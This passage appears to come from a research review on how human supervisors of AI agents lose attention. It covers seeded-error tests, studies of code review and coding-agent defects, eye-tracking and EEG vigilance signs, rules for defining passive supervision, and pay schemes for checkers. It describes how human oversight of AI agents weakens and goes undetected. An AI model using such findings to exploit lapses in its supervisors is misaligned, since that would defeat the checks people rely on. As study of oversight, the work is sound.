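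In one task, a function had to add up a gym member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge exposed the error. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero total and known that something was wrong.

The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 cases with a silent defect for which they had a result:

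| Stage that the programmer reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Programmers fixed another two defects without following this path, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39 percent. Of the 43 failures, only six came from people who relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23 cases the programmer did only generic checking, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its work. In five they tested for a plausible problem that was not there. In another five they had proof of the defect on the screen but misread it, and in four they recognized the defect but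 could not fix it.

Most of these people were visibly busy, but they struggled to work out what could be wrong with this particular function. This was partly a matter of skill. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A break is unlikely to help someone who doesn't know that refunds need a separate test.

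### What changed between the rounds

After seeing their first-round results, the programmers improved from 28 to 51 percent. The clearest improvement was in recognizing defects. In the first round, four of the 15 programmers who produced evidence of a defect failed to understand it, compared with one of 20 in the second. The improvement did not come from checking more often, since more than nine in ten had already done some extra checking in the first round.

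One participant said that after failing a task they had thought was correct, they suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. A supervisor might react the same way to an audit that uncovered missed errors, which is encouraging for testers who want to improve oversight. The first-round figure is more useful for estimating ordinary performance, though it probably still overstates it, because two of every three tasks contained a defect.

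A visible failure had a less reliable effect. Programmers caught about two in five silent defects whether the visible failure in that round came before or after. A difference appeared only when the researchers looked at how closely the defect followed the failure. Programmers caught 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from just six people. Each person also met the three conditions in the same order in both rounds, so everyone had seen a visible failure before the second round began, which would make a lasting rise in suspicion hard to detect. The idea that one success restores trust is worth testing with many more people and a randomly chosen gap between the failure and the next defect.

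Each participant saw only two silent defects, with feedback between them, so the experiment did not test long sessions. Smartwatch measurements suggested that participants became calmer as the session went on, but these measurements did not distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

### Confidence, time and gaze

The programmers' confidence poorly predicted whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence barely differed between the defects they resolved and those they missed, and it hardly fell after they saw their first-round results.

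Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen programmers each resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the defect they resolved. Comparing ratings between people was of little use, because one person may give a 4 for less work than another gives a 3. A tester could ask each supervisor to rate several items and look for a drop in that person's ratings, but ranking supervisors by their ratings would be unreliable.

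The largest difference was in time spent. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, some of the extra time went to repairing the defect and testing the repair. To use time as evidence of careful reading, the tester would have to stop timing when the programmer first recognizes the problem.

Participants also wore glasses that tracked their eyes. In the pooled data, those who resolved defects fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute. But the 16 people with one success and one failure tended to look at more points per minute when they succeeded. The pooled result apparently reflected differences between people, and Dissanayake and colleagues concluded that general eye movements were not a reliable marker. They did not rule out a more specific measure, such as whether the person looked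 at the line of code containing the defect.

### Wrong suggestions and tired programmers

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, which the user accepts by pressing Tab. During a 60-minute exercise, the tool occasionally gave deliberately wrong suggestions to 55 students on an introductory programming course, who had not been told to expect them. One such suggestion counted down when the program needed to count up.

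Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted more of the wrong suggestions, with a correlation of 0.73, but part of that relation is nearly automatic. If one student accepts 90 percent of all suggestions without reading them and another accepts 10 percent, also without reading, the first will accept about nine times as many wrong ones, even though neither is distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones. To find out which students were paying attention, the researchers would have to compare each student's acceptance rate for wrong suggestions with the same student's rate for correct ones.

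How long students took to respond to a suggestion was only weakly related to whether they caught the wrong ones. Students who took longer missed slightly fewer wrong suggestions, but they also tended to do slightly worse on the exercise overall. A long pause may mean careful thought or confusion, and an expert may respond quickly after seeing at once that a line is useless. Hutchison and colleagues did not analyse whether students accepted more wrong suggestions as the hour went on. Their tool would suit that purpose well because it can plant several errors per person in ordinary programming work. However, the students were beginners, so their results may not carry over to professionals.

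Checking an assistant's work may be tiring. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks and compared three ways of using an AI assistant with working alone. All three used the same AI model, so differences between them came from the design of the interface. Overall, the assistant made the work faster, less demanding and more accurate. The researchers measured how much checking and repair each person had to do with an index that combined failed attempts, the time before the code first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches of activity. This index partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

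The index reflects task difficulty as well as checking, because a hard task also causes failures, rewriting and pauses, and can tire people for reasons other than checking. Fan and colleagues recorded how tired people became, but they did not plant errors to see whether the tired ones missed more. Adding silent defects to the first and last tasks, and rotating them between participants, would connect the two lines of research by showing whether the interface that requires the most checking early in a session leaves people less able to check later.

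## Signs that a supervisor has stopped looking

A clerk in the invoice test sees a seeded error only about once every 15 minutes, so testers also record signs of attention that they can observe throughout the session.

| Sign | What the tester records | What might suggest that the supervisor has stopped looking | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Seconds between the item's appearance and the answer | Answers too quick for anyone to have read the item | Skill, or an obviously harmless item |
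| Opened evidence | Which documents the supervisor opens, and for how long | Approvals without opening the document that would reveal an error | The supervisor already knows what it contains |
| Comments | Their number, length and wording | Fewer or emptier comments | Better work, with less to criticize |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, how often they move, blinks | Long stares, or no look at the evidence | Tired eyes, or a familiar screen |
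| Brain activity | Electrical or magnetic signals from the head | Signals that usually accompany low alertness or poor processing | Practice, or changes in the equipment |
| Self-report | Ratings of alertness, boredom or thoroughness | Low ratings | Poor memory, or a wish to look good |

### Checking a sign against seeded errors

A sign is useful to the extent that it predicts misses. To check this, the tester measures the sign over the few payments before each seeded error, then compares its values before caught errors with its values before missed ones. Measuring it on the faulty payment itself can mislead, because a clerk who notices something odd will slow down and open more documents, and the extra time would then be a result of noticing the error.

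The tester should compare catches and misses by the same person, since people differ in how fast they read and how often they blink. The catches and misses should also come from the same part of the session. Suppose clerks blink a lot before 20 percent of the errors in the first hour and 60 percent of those in the last. They miss 20 percent of errors in the first hour and 40 percent in the last, whether or not they have been blinking a lot. If each hour contains 240 errors and the tester pools the two hours, clerks miss 35 percent of errors after frequent blinking and 27 percent of the rest. Pooling makes blinking seem to predict misses, although it makes no difference within either hour.

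Finally, the tester should try out the sign on people whose results played no part in choosing the cut-off.

### Time per item and opened evidence

Very short approval times are the most informative. If the fastest attentive reader in a pilot needs three seconds to read a command, an engineer who approves it in half a second hasn't read it. A long time is much less informative, because the engineer may have been answering an email. Anthropic didn't report approval times for its 1,053 testers, though those times might have shown whether the people who missed the dangerous command had read it.

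People sometimes answer more slowly as their attention fades. In the moving-dots experiment by Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues, correct responses slowed over time when faulty dots were rare and sped up when faulty dots were common. The tester should therefore use the seeded errors to check whether faster or slower responses accompany more misses.

The review timer should run only while the item is on the screen. In *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of people who review code written by AI agents, the median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, so it is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the code.

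Testers can learn more from whether supervisors open the evidence than from how long they look at a prompt. For example, an agent might ask to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it allows whatever code the file contains. An engineer could study the prompt for a minute and learn nothing about that code without opening the file.

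In the invoice test, the tester could divide the seeded errors according to whether the clerk opened the document that would reveal the error. The results might look like this:

| | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|
| Errors for which the clerk opened the document | 210 | 150 |
| Caught | 189 (90%) | 135 (90%) |
| Errors for which the clerk did not open it | 30 | 90 |
| Caught | 3 (10%) | 9 (10%) |
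| All errors caught | 192 of 240 (80%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |

The whole decline here comes from clerks opening the document less often. If they had also caught a smaller share of the errors when they did open it, they would probably have been reading less carefully too.

The table can't prove that opening the document helped clerks catch errors. Some clerks may open it because they already suspect something, and those who open documents most may be better at the job. The tester should also check how often clerks open documents for payments that look normal.

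### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* looked for signs of declining attention in ordinary work, using public records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people. Each person had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by coding agents during about seven months of 2025. The researchers divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last, while inline comments, which reviewers attach to specific lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

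From the earlier half of their own reviews to the later half, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and the rest did not change.

General leniency doesn't explain the rise in approvals of agents' changes, because approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of changes written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 31 percent of the agents' changes and 38 percent of the human ones. By June, the rate for human changes had fallen to 29 percent, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten percentage points higher. This comparison is between groups, however, because only 26 reviewers had enough data to be followed individually across both periods.

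The comparison also can't rule out that the agents' code improved. All four agents that the study analysed separately received updates in 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality. A careful reviewer would approve more changes if fewer of them contained faults.

*Habituation at the Gate* argues that review comments point to declining effort, because reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer of them. But better code would produce the same link, since reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write about.

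Two other checks make it somewhat less likely that better code explains the rise. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, and in a statistical model the rise was tied more to each reviewer's experience than to the date. But changes of the same size can contain fewer mistakes. Experience is also hard to separate from the date, because each person's later reviews came later in the year and the median was 17 reviews per person. The rise was statistically clear for only one of the four agents, GitHub Copilot. For the other three, the confidence intervals included the possibility of no change.

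The kinds of changes people reviewed may have shifted too. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' changes that went into projects without review fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent by February 2026. If projects started reviewing routine changes they used to accept unread, the approval rate would rise even if reviewers were as strict as before.

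With the projects' consent, a tester could settle the question by seeding errors that are equally hard to catch into changes reviewers see early and late in their experience with an agent. If reviewers missed more of the late errors, better code could not explain the difference.

### The wording of comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reexamines the same reviews to see whether reviewers' language reveals declining attention. It checks 10,104 comments for varied vocabulary, unpredictable wording, references to specific code, and suggestions or questions. None of these measures declined consistently as reviewers gained experience, even among longer comments.

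A less direct method did find a change. The researchers used a language model to convert each comment into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and reviewers' later comments differed from their own earlier ones more than chance would explain. The researchers also used a classifier to predict whether five comments in a row came from the later half of a reviewer's comments. It scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that rewards finding the late comments without mislabelling early ones, but calling every group "late" would have scored 0.71.

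Yu and colleagues consider the change in reviewers' comments a usable signal for monitoring habituation. That seems premature, because "late" refers only to the comments' position in the sequence. Nobody knows whether the reviewers were missing more defects by then, and a reviewer who had moved to a different part of the project would also write different comments.

The wording of comments is unlikely to give an early warning either. Yu and colleagues found that changes in the approval rate predicted later changes in how often comments referred to specific code, but only weakly the other way round. They also found that the approval rate rose gradually, although an average over all reviewers could hide abrupt changes in individuals.

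### Eye movements

A supervisor may disengage from the task temporarily or become less alert overall. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to distinguish these states using measurements of people's eyes. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. Whenever the altitude, speed, heading or flap setting changed markedly, they had to judge whether it had moved in the same direction as the previous marked change. These changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The researchers assumed that long waits would cause disengagement and that time on task would reduce vigilance.

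After longer waits, people moved their eyes less, looked at fewer points for longer, and then responded more slowly. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their eyelids narrowed. The eyelid result became uncertain when the analysis allowed the trend to differ between people. If the two patterns hold up, they could help a tester distinguish a disengaged supervisor, who may need more to do, from a drowsy one, who may need a break.

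So far, the link between blinking and performance is weak. People gave the right answer about 90 percent of the time, and their accuracy did not clearly change with the length of the wait or time on task. Their responses did not slow over the session. More blinking may therefore have reflected tired eyes rather than a loss of attention.

Ficarella and colleagues also trained a classifier on eye measurements from the six seconds before each change. It predicted whether a response would be fast or slow with at most 56 percent accuracy, when chance was 50 percent. It did not predict misses. The analysis left out trials without an answer, about one in ten, in which a person is most likely to have stopped looking.

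For the engineer with the permission prompts, a more useful sign to record would be whether their eyes rested on the folder name, because they can't have read it without looking. The tester could check this sign the same way as opened documents, by comparing the engineer's catch rates when they did and did not look at the evidence of an error.

### Brain activity

Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues came closest to what a tester needs, because they predicted actual misses. They recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brain activity of 21 students watching the moving dots, and trained a program to estimate from these signals how far each dot was from the object it might hit. The program was less accurate when the student went on to miss a faulty dot, which suggests that the student's brain had processed the distance less well. The researchers then used inaccurate estimates to predict misses.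 These predictions were right 59 percent of the time when a dot had been visible for only 80 milliseconds, more than a second before a response was needed. Accuracy rose to 65 percent as the dot came closer, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Accuracy of 65 percent is an achievement, but it is too low for an alarm about single items. Suppose a clerk reads 228 of 240 payments properly and approves the other 12 without paying attention, and a device classifies each kind of payment correctly 65 percent of the time. It would flag about eight of the 12, along with about 80 of the payments the clerk had read properly.

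The same device could be much better at detecting a long lapse. If a clerk stopped paying attention for 20 payments in a row, it would flag at least 11 of them about 88 percent of the time. An attentive clerk would trigger that many flags only about 5 percent of the time. These figures assume the device's mistakes are independent, which may be optimistic.

The method is also hard to use in practice. The recordings required a magnetically shielded room, and researchers must know what information to look for in the brain. The distance of a dot is simple enough to look for, but nobody has a comparable way to detect whether an engineer has understood that a folder holds the only backup.

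Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is more practical. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, first tested 13 students who had to press a key whenever a red circle appeared. Their responses slowed within ten minutes and an EEG index changed too, but the two were only weakly correlated (−0.24).

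The researchers then tested professional air traffic controllers, ten according to the paper's summary and 14 according to its methods section. The controllers supervised simulated traffic, based on real flights at Munich airport, for 45 minutes at a time. The EEG index distinguished high from low vigilance with up to 84 percent accuracy. It was only somewhat less accurate with just two electrodes, which is encouraging for use at work.

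Sebastiani and colleagues trained the index by labelling the first five minutes of a 15-minute session "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance", so the 84 percent does not refer to missed errors. During the first five minutes, they also asked the controllers two questions about the traffic. The index may therefore have picked up boredom, the effect of the questions, or anything else that changed with time, such as the contact between the electrodes and the skin. The researchers would have had to plant conflicts between aircraft to learn whether controllers with a low score missed more of them.

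Brain activity can also change without any loss of performance. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, analysed EEG recordings from 18 people who supervised a simulated aircraft. On each of 300 trials over two days, the aircraft chose to turn left or right to avoid an obstacle, and the participant judged whether the choice was correct. The aircraft chose wrongly 40 percent of the time.

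By the end of the sessions, participants' theta waves, slow brain waves that researchers associate with monitoring for errors, had become weaker after the aircraft's choice. Alpha waves, which are slightly faster, were weaker immediately after the choice but stronger about half a second later when the choice was correct. Yet participants judged 97.6 percent of the choices correctly and their accuracy did not fall, so an alarm based on these brain waves would have warned of a problem that did not show up in their decisions.

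Perhaps the participants had learned to do the task with less effort, or perhaps their attention had declined but the task was too easy for this to matter. The simulation froze until they answered, errors were common, and they had a break after every 25 trials. Testing the same people with rare errors and a time limit could show whether the weaker theta waves are an early warning or a harmless result of practice.

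### What supervisors report

Supervisors can explain behaviour that a log only records. Software practitioners studied by Salerno and colleagues said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals may therefore come from habit or haste rather than growing trust in the agent.

Alertness ratings predict errors less well. In the simulator study by Somon and colleagues, average sleepiness rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale during a session, and boredom also rose, but accuracy stayed the same. People can also be confident when they have missed an error, as were the programmers who were sure of code that contained a defect.

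Ratings collected after a session depend on the supervisor's memory, but asking for them during the task interrupts it and, like Mackworth's telephone call, may restore attention. A tester could ask at a few random moments and separately analyse any seeded errors that come soon afterwards.

Supervisors' reports that they missed a problem can be accurate even when their results are good. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people used websites with manipulative designs, either alone or while supervising an agent. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising. Yet they said they hadn't noticed it 66 percent of the time when supervising, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Both findings could be accurate if the agent sometimes avoided the manipulation without the supervisor noticing it.

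### Which signs can give a warning

The best signs that an AI agent's supervisor has stopped looking are probably repeated approvals without opening the evidence and repeated answers given too quickly to have read it. Ordinary software can record both, and both bear directly on whether the supervisor could have noticed an error. A drop in supervisors' own ratings of how thoroughly they checked may also help. Blinks, brain waves and the wording of comments aren't ready to be used this way, because nobody has shown that they predict which of an agent's errors a supervisor will miss.

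Even the best signs can't replace a measured catch rate. A clerk may open the delivery record and misread it, or not know what to look for. A sign can also become unreliable when the job changes. If the developer adds the delivered quantity to the main screen, clerks will have less reason to open the record, so they will look careless in the log even though they may be catching more errors.

Testers therefore need to keep planting errors, but the signs can help them decide when to do it. If a clerk approves 20 payments in a row without opening anything, the software could plant an extra error among the next few. Testers should leave these extra errors out of the overall catch rate, because they appear when the clerk seems most likely to miss them.

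## Deciding what passive supervision means

Once the developer of the invoice agent knows how a clerk's catch rate changes over a morning, someone has to decide how low it can fall before the clerk's approval stops counting as a check. Four reasonable rules can each put that point at a different time for the same clerk.

### Four definitions of the passive point

The passive point is the time from which a tester treats a supervisor as passive. A tester could place it where:

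- the catch rate falls below a fixed minimum, such as 70 percent
- the catch rate falls below a set share of the person's own starting rate, such as half
- the person returns wrong payments no more often than someone who isn't looking
- the expected loss from missed errors exceeds a limit, such as $200 per half-hour

Suppose one clerk, who handles 40 payments per half-hour, takes the three-hour test on 50 mornings, with two new errors seeded in each half-hour. Across the 50 mornings, each half-hour of the test then includes 100 seeded errors and 1,900 correct payments. In real work, one payment in 240 is wrong, and each error the clerk misses costs the company $3,000 on average. If the clerk caught nothing, the expected loss would be $500 per half-hour.

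| Minutes | Seeded errors caught | Correct payments returned | Expected loss per half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 84% | 8% | $80 |
| 30–60 | 76% | 8% | $120 |
| 60–90 | 66% | 7% | $170 |
| 90–120 | 48% | 7% | $260 |
| 120–150 | 30% | 6% | $350 |
| 150–180 | 6% | 5% | $470 |

The clerk counts as passive from minute 60 under the fixed minimum, minute 90 under the loss limit, minute 120 under the rule based on the clerk's own starting performance, and minute 150 under the comparison with not looking. A change-point model could give more exact times, but the times would still differ between definitions.

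A fixed minimum catch rate is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for how much harm the errors do. A clerk who caught a steady 65 percent of errors would also count as passive from the first minute, even if that clerk read every document.

Comparing people's catch rates with their own starting rates shows change well, but it favours those who start badly. A clerk who falls from 98 to 48 percent crosses the threshold, while one who falls from 40 to 25 percent does not, even though the first still catches almost twice as many errors.

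The comparison with not looking is closest to passive supervision in the strict sense, which means continuing to approve without checking in any way that could reveal an error. It comes far too late to serve as a safety limit, because this clerk was already missing 70 percent of errors half an hour earlier. It is also hard to establish, because with six catches out of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 percent, and the clerk may still have been noticing a few errors.

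The loss limit measures what the company cares about, but the passive point can move even when the clerk's behaviour hasn't changed. If the average wrong payment cost $6,000, the clerk would cross the limit at minute 30. If the agent made half as many errors, the clerk would not cross it until minute 150. The result depends on the agent and the size of the payments as well as the clerk, so it would be unfair to grade the clerk by it.

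For most companies, the loss limit is the best basis for deciding when the human check needs support. The word "passive" is better kept for supervisors whose catch rate and record of opened documents both suggest they have stopped looking.

The tester also has to decide how to handle uncertainty. The clerk caught 66 errors out of 100 between minutes 60 and 90, but the confidence interval runs from about 56 to 75 percent, so the true rate could be above the 70 percent minimum. If the tester calls the clerk passive only when the whole interval is below 70 percent, the passive point moves to minute 90. If the tester calls the clerk passive unless the whole interval is above 70 percent, it moves to minute 30, because the interval for the second half-hour also includes 70. The second, stricter standard makes more sense when a company relies on clerks to prevent serious losses, because the company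 is the one claiming that the check works.

The tester should write down the rule, the threshold and how uncertainty will be handled before the test. Otherwise, after seeing the results, a developer who wants long shifts can place the start of passive supervision at minute 150, and one who wants to sell an automatic checker can place it at minute 30.

### Three causes of a miss

None of the four rules shows why the clerk let an error through. The clerk may not have looked at the evidence, may have looked but not recognized the error, or may have noticed it and approved the payment anyway. The invoice test has two ways to distinguish these cases and needs a third.

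Testers can tell from the log of opened documents which errors the clerk didn't look at. To find the errors the clerk couldn't recognize, they show the clerk each missed payment again with all the documents open. They have to do this after the last of the 50 mornings, because it reveals the planted errors.

To identify errors the clerk noticed but let through, the tester can add a button that records a doubt without holding up the payment. The button might change the clerk's behaviour because it offers an easy alternative to returning a payment, so a cautious tester would provide it on only half of the mornings and compare the catch rates. As with vague comments, the doubts are informative only if the clerk records them more often for wrong payments than for correct ones.

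Suppose the clerk had the button throughout, and the 70 misses between minutes 120 and 150 divide as follows:

| What the records show | Misses | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't open the document, but finds the error when shown it again | 36 | Did not look |
| Didn't open the document, and can't find the error when shown it again | 9 | Did not look, and could not have told |
| Opened the document, and can't find the error when shown it again | 11 | Looked but could not tell |
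| Opened the document, recorded no doubt, but finds the error when shown it again | 4 | Looked too briefly or carelessly |
| Opened the document, recorded a doubt, but approved the payment | 10 | Noticed but did not act |

Getting the clerk to open every document could prevent at most 36 of these misses, not 45, because in nine cases the clerk wouldn't have recognized the error. Those nine and the 11 that the clerk looked at call for training or clearer evidence on the screen. For the ten doubtful approvals, the developer could make it quicker to return a payment, or a manager could make clear that clerks won't be blamed for delays. Some of these clerks may also have doubts too weak to act on, or may trust the agent over their own judgement, as the physicians in the heart-sound study sometimes did.

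A single test morning has only 12 errors, which is too few to produce a table like this for one person, but a group of 60 clerks would provide enough data.

### Why a miss does not prove complacency

Even a clerk who didn't look may have done nothing wrong. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued this in 2000 about operators who divide their attention between several instruments. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation, quotes their objection that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

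Nobody can look at everything at once, so even an operator with an ideal pattern of glances will miss some brief events. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, as in the flight simulations that Parasuraman and others used to study complacency. If an operator's other duties make it best to glance at the gauge every 15 seconds, the operator will see two-thirds of the faults. An operator who sees only half of them is probably glancing about every 20 seconds. This five-second gap is the evidence of complacency, and a tester who counts only misses can't calculate it without knowing the ideal interval.

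*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply that standard for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It calculates the best way to divide attention and assigns a penalty to departures from it. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had the monitoring pattern with the larger penalty. This supports the original claim of complacency better than a count of misses does.

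The model also implies that operators in that simulation should look equally often whether or not the automation is reliable. This can't be true of every job, because when checking takes time a person could use for something else, how much checking is worthwhile depends on how often it will reveal an error.

### What a check is worth

Suppose it takes a clerk one minute to check a payment, the check catches 80 percent of errors, and one payment in 1,000 is wrong. If a missed error costs the company the equivalent of 500 minutes of staff time, the average benefit of a check is

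1/1,000 × 0.80 × 500 = 0.4 minutes.

The check takes more time than it saves. If a missed error wastes 5,000 minutes, the same check saves 4 minutes on average, and the clerk should make it. The check breaks even when a missed error wastes 1,250 minutes.

A sensible clerk wouldn't treat all payments alike, however. Suppose 50 payments in every 1,000 go to suppliers who have recently changed their bank details, and these 50 contain half of all the errors. One in 100 of these payments is wrong, so when a missed error loses 500 minutes, checking one of them is worth 4 minutes, while checking any of the other 950 is worth only about 0.2 minutes. The best strategy is to check the 50 and approve the rest unread, which takes 50 minutes instead of 1,000 and catches 40 percent of all errors.

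In a test of oversight, this clerk would have a poor catch rate and would approve hundreds of payments without opening a document. Yet the clerk is doing exactly what is justified by the time the company would lose to checks and errors. If an error lost the company 5,000 minutes, checking even an ordinary payment would be worth about 2 minutes, and the same behaviour would be complacent.

Seeding many errors also makes each check more valuable. In the invoice test, one payment in 20 is wrong, which raises the value of a check from 0.4 to 20 minutes if an error causes a loss of 500 minutes. Participants who work out roughly how common errors are therefore have good reason to check more.

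Average losses can be a poor guide when a single error could be ruinous or irreversible. An engineer who approves deleting the only backup can't make up for the loss by saving a minute on each of the next thousand prompts. In such cases, a company may reasonably insist on checks that average losses alone wouldn't justify.

### Why reliable AI makes vigilance expensive

In the calculation, the clerk spends the minute checking, but the company bears the loss if an error gets through. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this makes it harder to motivate people to check as AI gets better. When errors are rare, a person who approves everything is nearly always right, so it takes a large reward to make checking worthwhile.

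Suppose the company pays clerks a bonus for every payment that turns out to be correct. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 payments, checking raises the chance of a correct payment by only 0.08 percentage points. A one-minute check is then worth a clerk's time only if the bonus is at least 1,250 minutes' wages. But almost every payment is correct anyway, so the company would owe more than 20 hours' wages for nearly every payment a clerk handled. If the agent improved to one error in 10,000, the bonus would have to be ten times larger.

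According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company in this position may rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It may also do better with an AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people then know what to check. The clerk who checks only payments with new bank details benefits from this predictability.

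Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. As errors become rarer, the cost of keeping people vigilant grows without limit under any bonus scheme that depends only on whether the finished work is correct. More complicated schemes can slow this growth but not stop it.

Paying clerks only for the real errors they catch would be much cheaper on average, but the rewards would be very rare. With one error in 10,000 payments and 240 payments a morning, a clerk would encounter an error about once every 42 mornings. Yin and colleagues propose paying for planted errors instead. If one payment in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of 25 minutes' wages for each one caught is enough to make a one-minute check worthwhile. These bonuses cost the company an average of one minute's wages per payment, however reliable the agent becomes.

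The proposal is promising, but its supporting experiments used a formula to represent how much effort people make in response to pay, so they don't show how real clerks would respond. Clerks may also misjudge the agent. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgements affect effort. A clerk who believes the agent errs once in 10,000 payments, when it errs once in 1,000, will think a check is worth a tenth of its true value.

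As with threat image projection, a company that withdraws the bonuses after the test can't assume that its clerks will stay as vigilant.

### Experienced users who approve more and interrupt more

So far, the supervisor has had to approve every action. People who use coding agents can often choose to step in only when necessary, which makes passive supervision harder to recognize.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working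 until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned to recognize when they are needed. On this view, automatic approval makes better use of a person's limited attention, as when someone checks only the payments with new bank details.

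The less favourable reading is that people tire of prompts, turn them off and stop paying much attention. Anthropic itself cites approval fatigue as a reason users skip permissions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns pass without intervening. This doesn't prove neglect, since most of those turns may have needed no intervention, but it does show that the rise from 5 to 9 percent still leaves intervention uncommon.

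The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it appears. A new user can stop an action by denying a prompt, but someone who has turned prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose new users interrupt in 5 turns out of 100 and deny a prompt in another 6, while experienced users with automatic approval interrupt in 9. The experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often, but they intervene in fewer turns overall (9 rather than 11).

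Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. Anthropic's model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that they may use automatic approval more because new users start with manual approval by default. People who dislike the agent may also give up before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

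Data on Anthropic's staff are just as ambiguous. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they were missing more of its remaining errors. Rising approval rates in code review could have the same two explanations.

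Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue instead that long use of AI agents weakens the abilities that supervisors need. The user has to do their own work while also judging the agent's choices, foreseeing their consequences and answering its prompts. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them properly. Meanwhile, as Bainbridge warned, the user's skill fades from lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents on the approvals of inattentive users, the next agents may learn the users' mistakes.

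Although their conclusions differ, neither side thinks asking people to approve every action is enough. Anthropic advises regulators against requiring such approval and says people should be in a position to intervene when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to pause at important moments and help users regain their understanding of what is happening. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognize fatigue and give them work that preserves their skills.

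They disagree about whether people who stop approving individual actions still understand enough to intervene at the right time. Anthropic's figures can't settle this, because they don't include how many harmful actions users failed to stop. Mitchell and colleagues have broad evidence that automation can erode skill and attention, but much of it comes from other settings, such as writing essays with a chatbot. This evidence doesn't show how quickly agent supervisors get worse at catching errors, or whether they all do.

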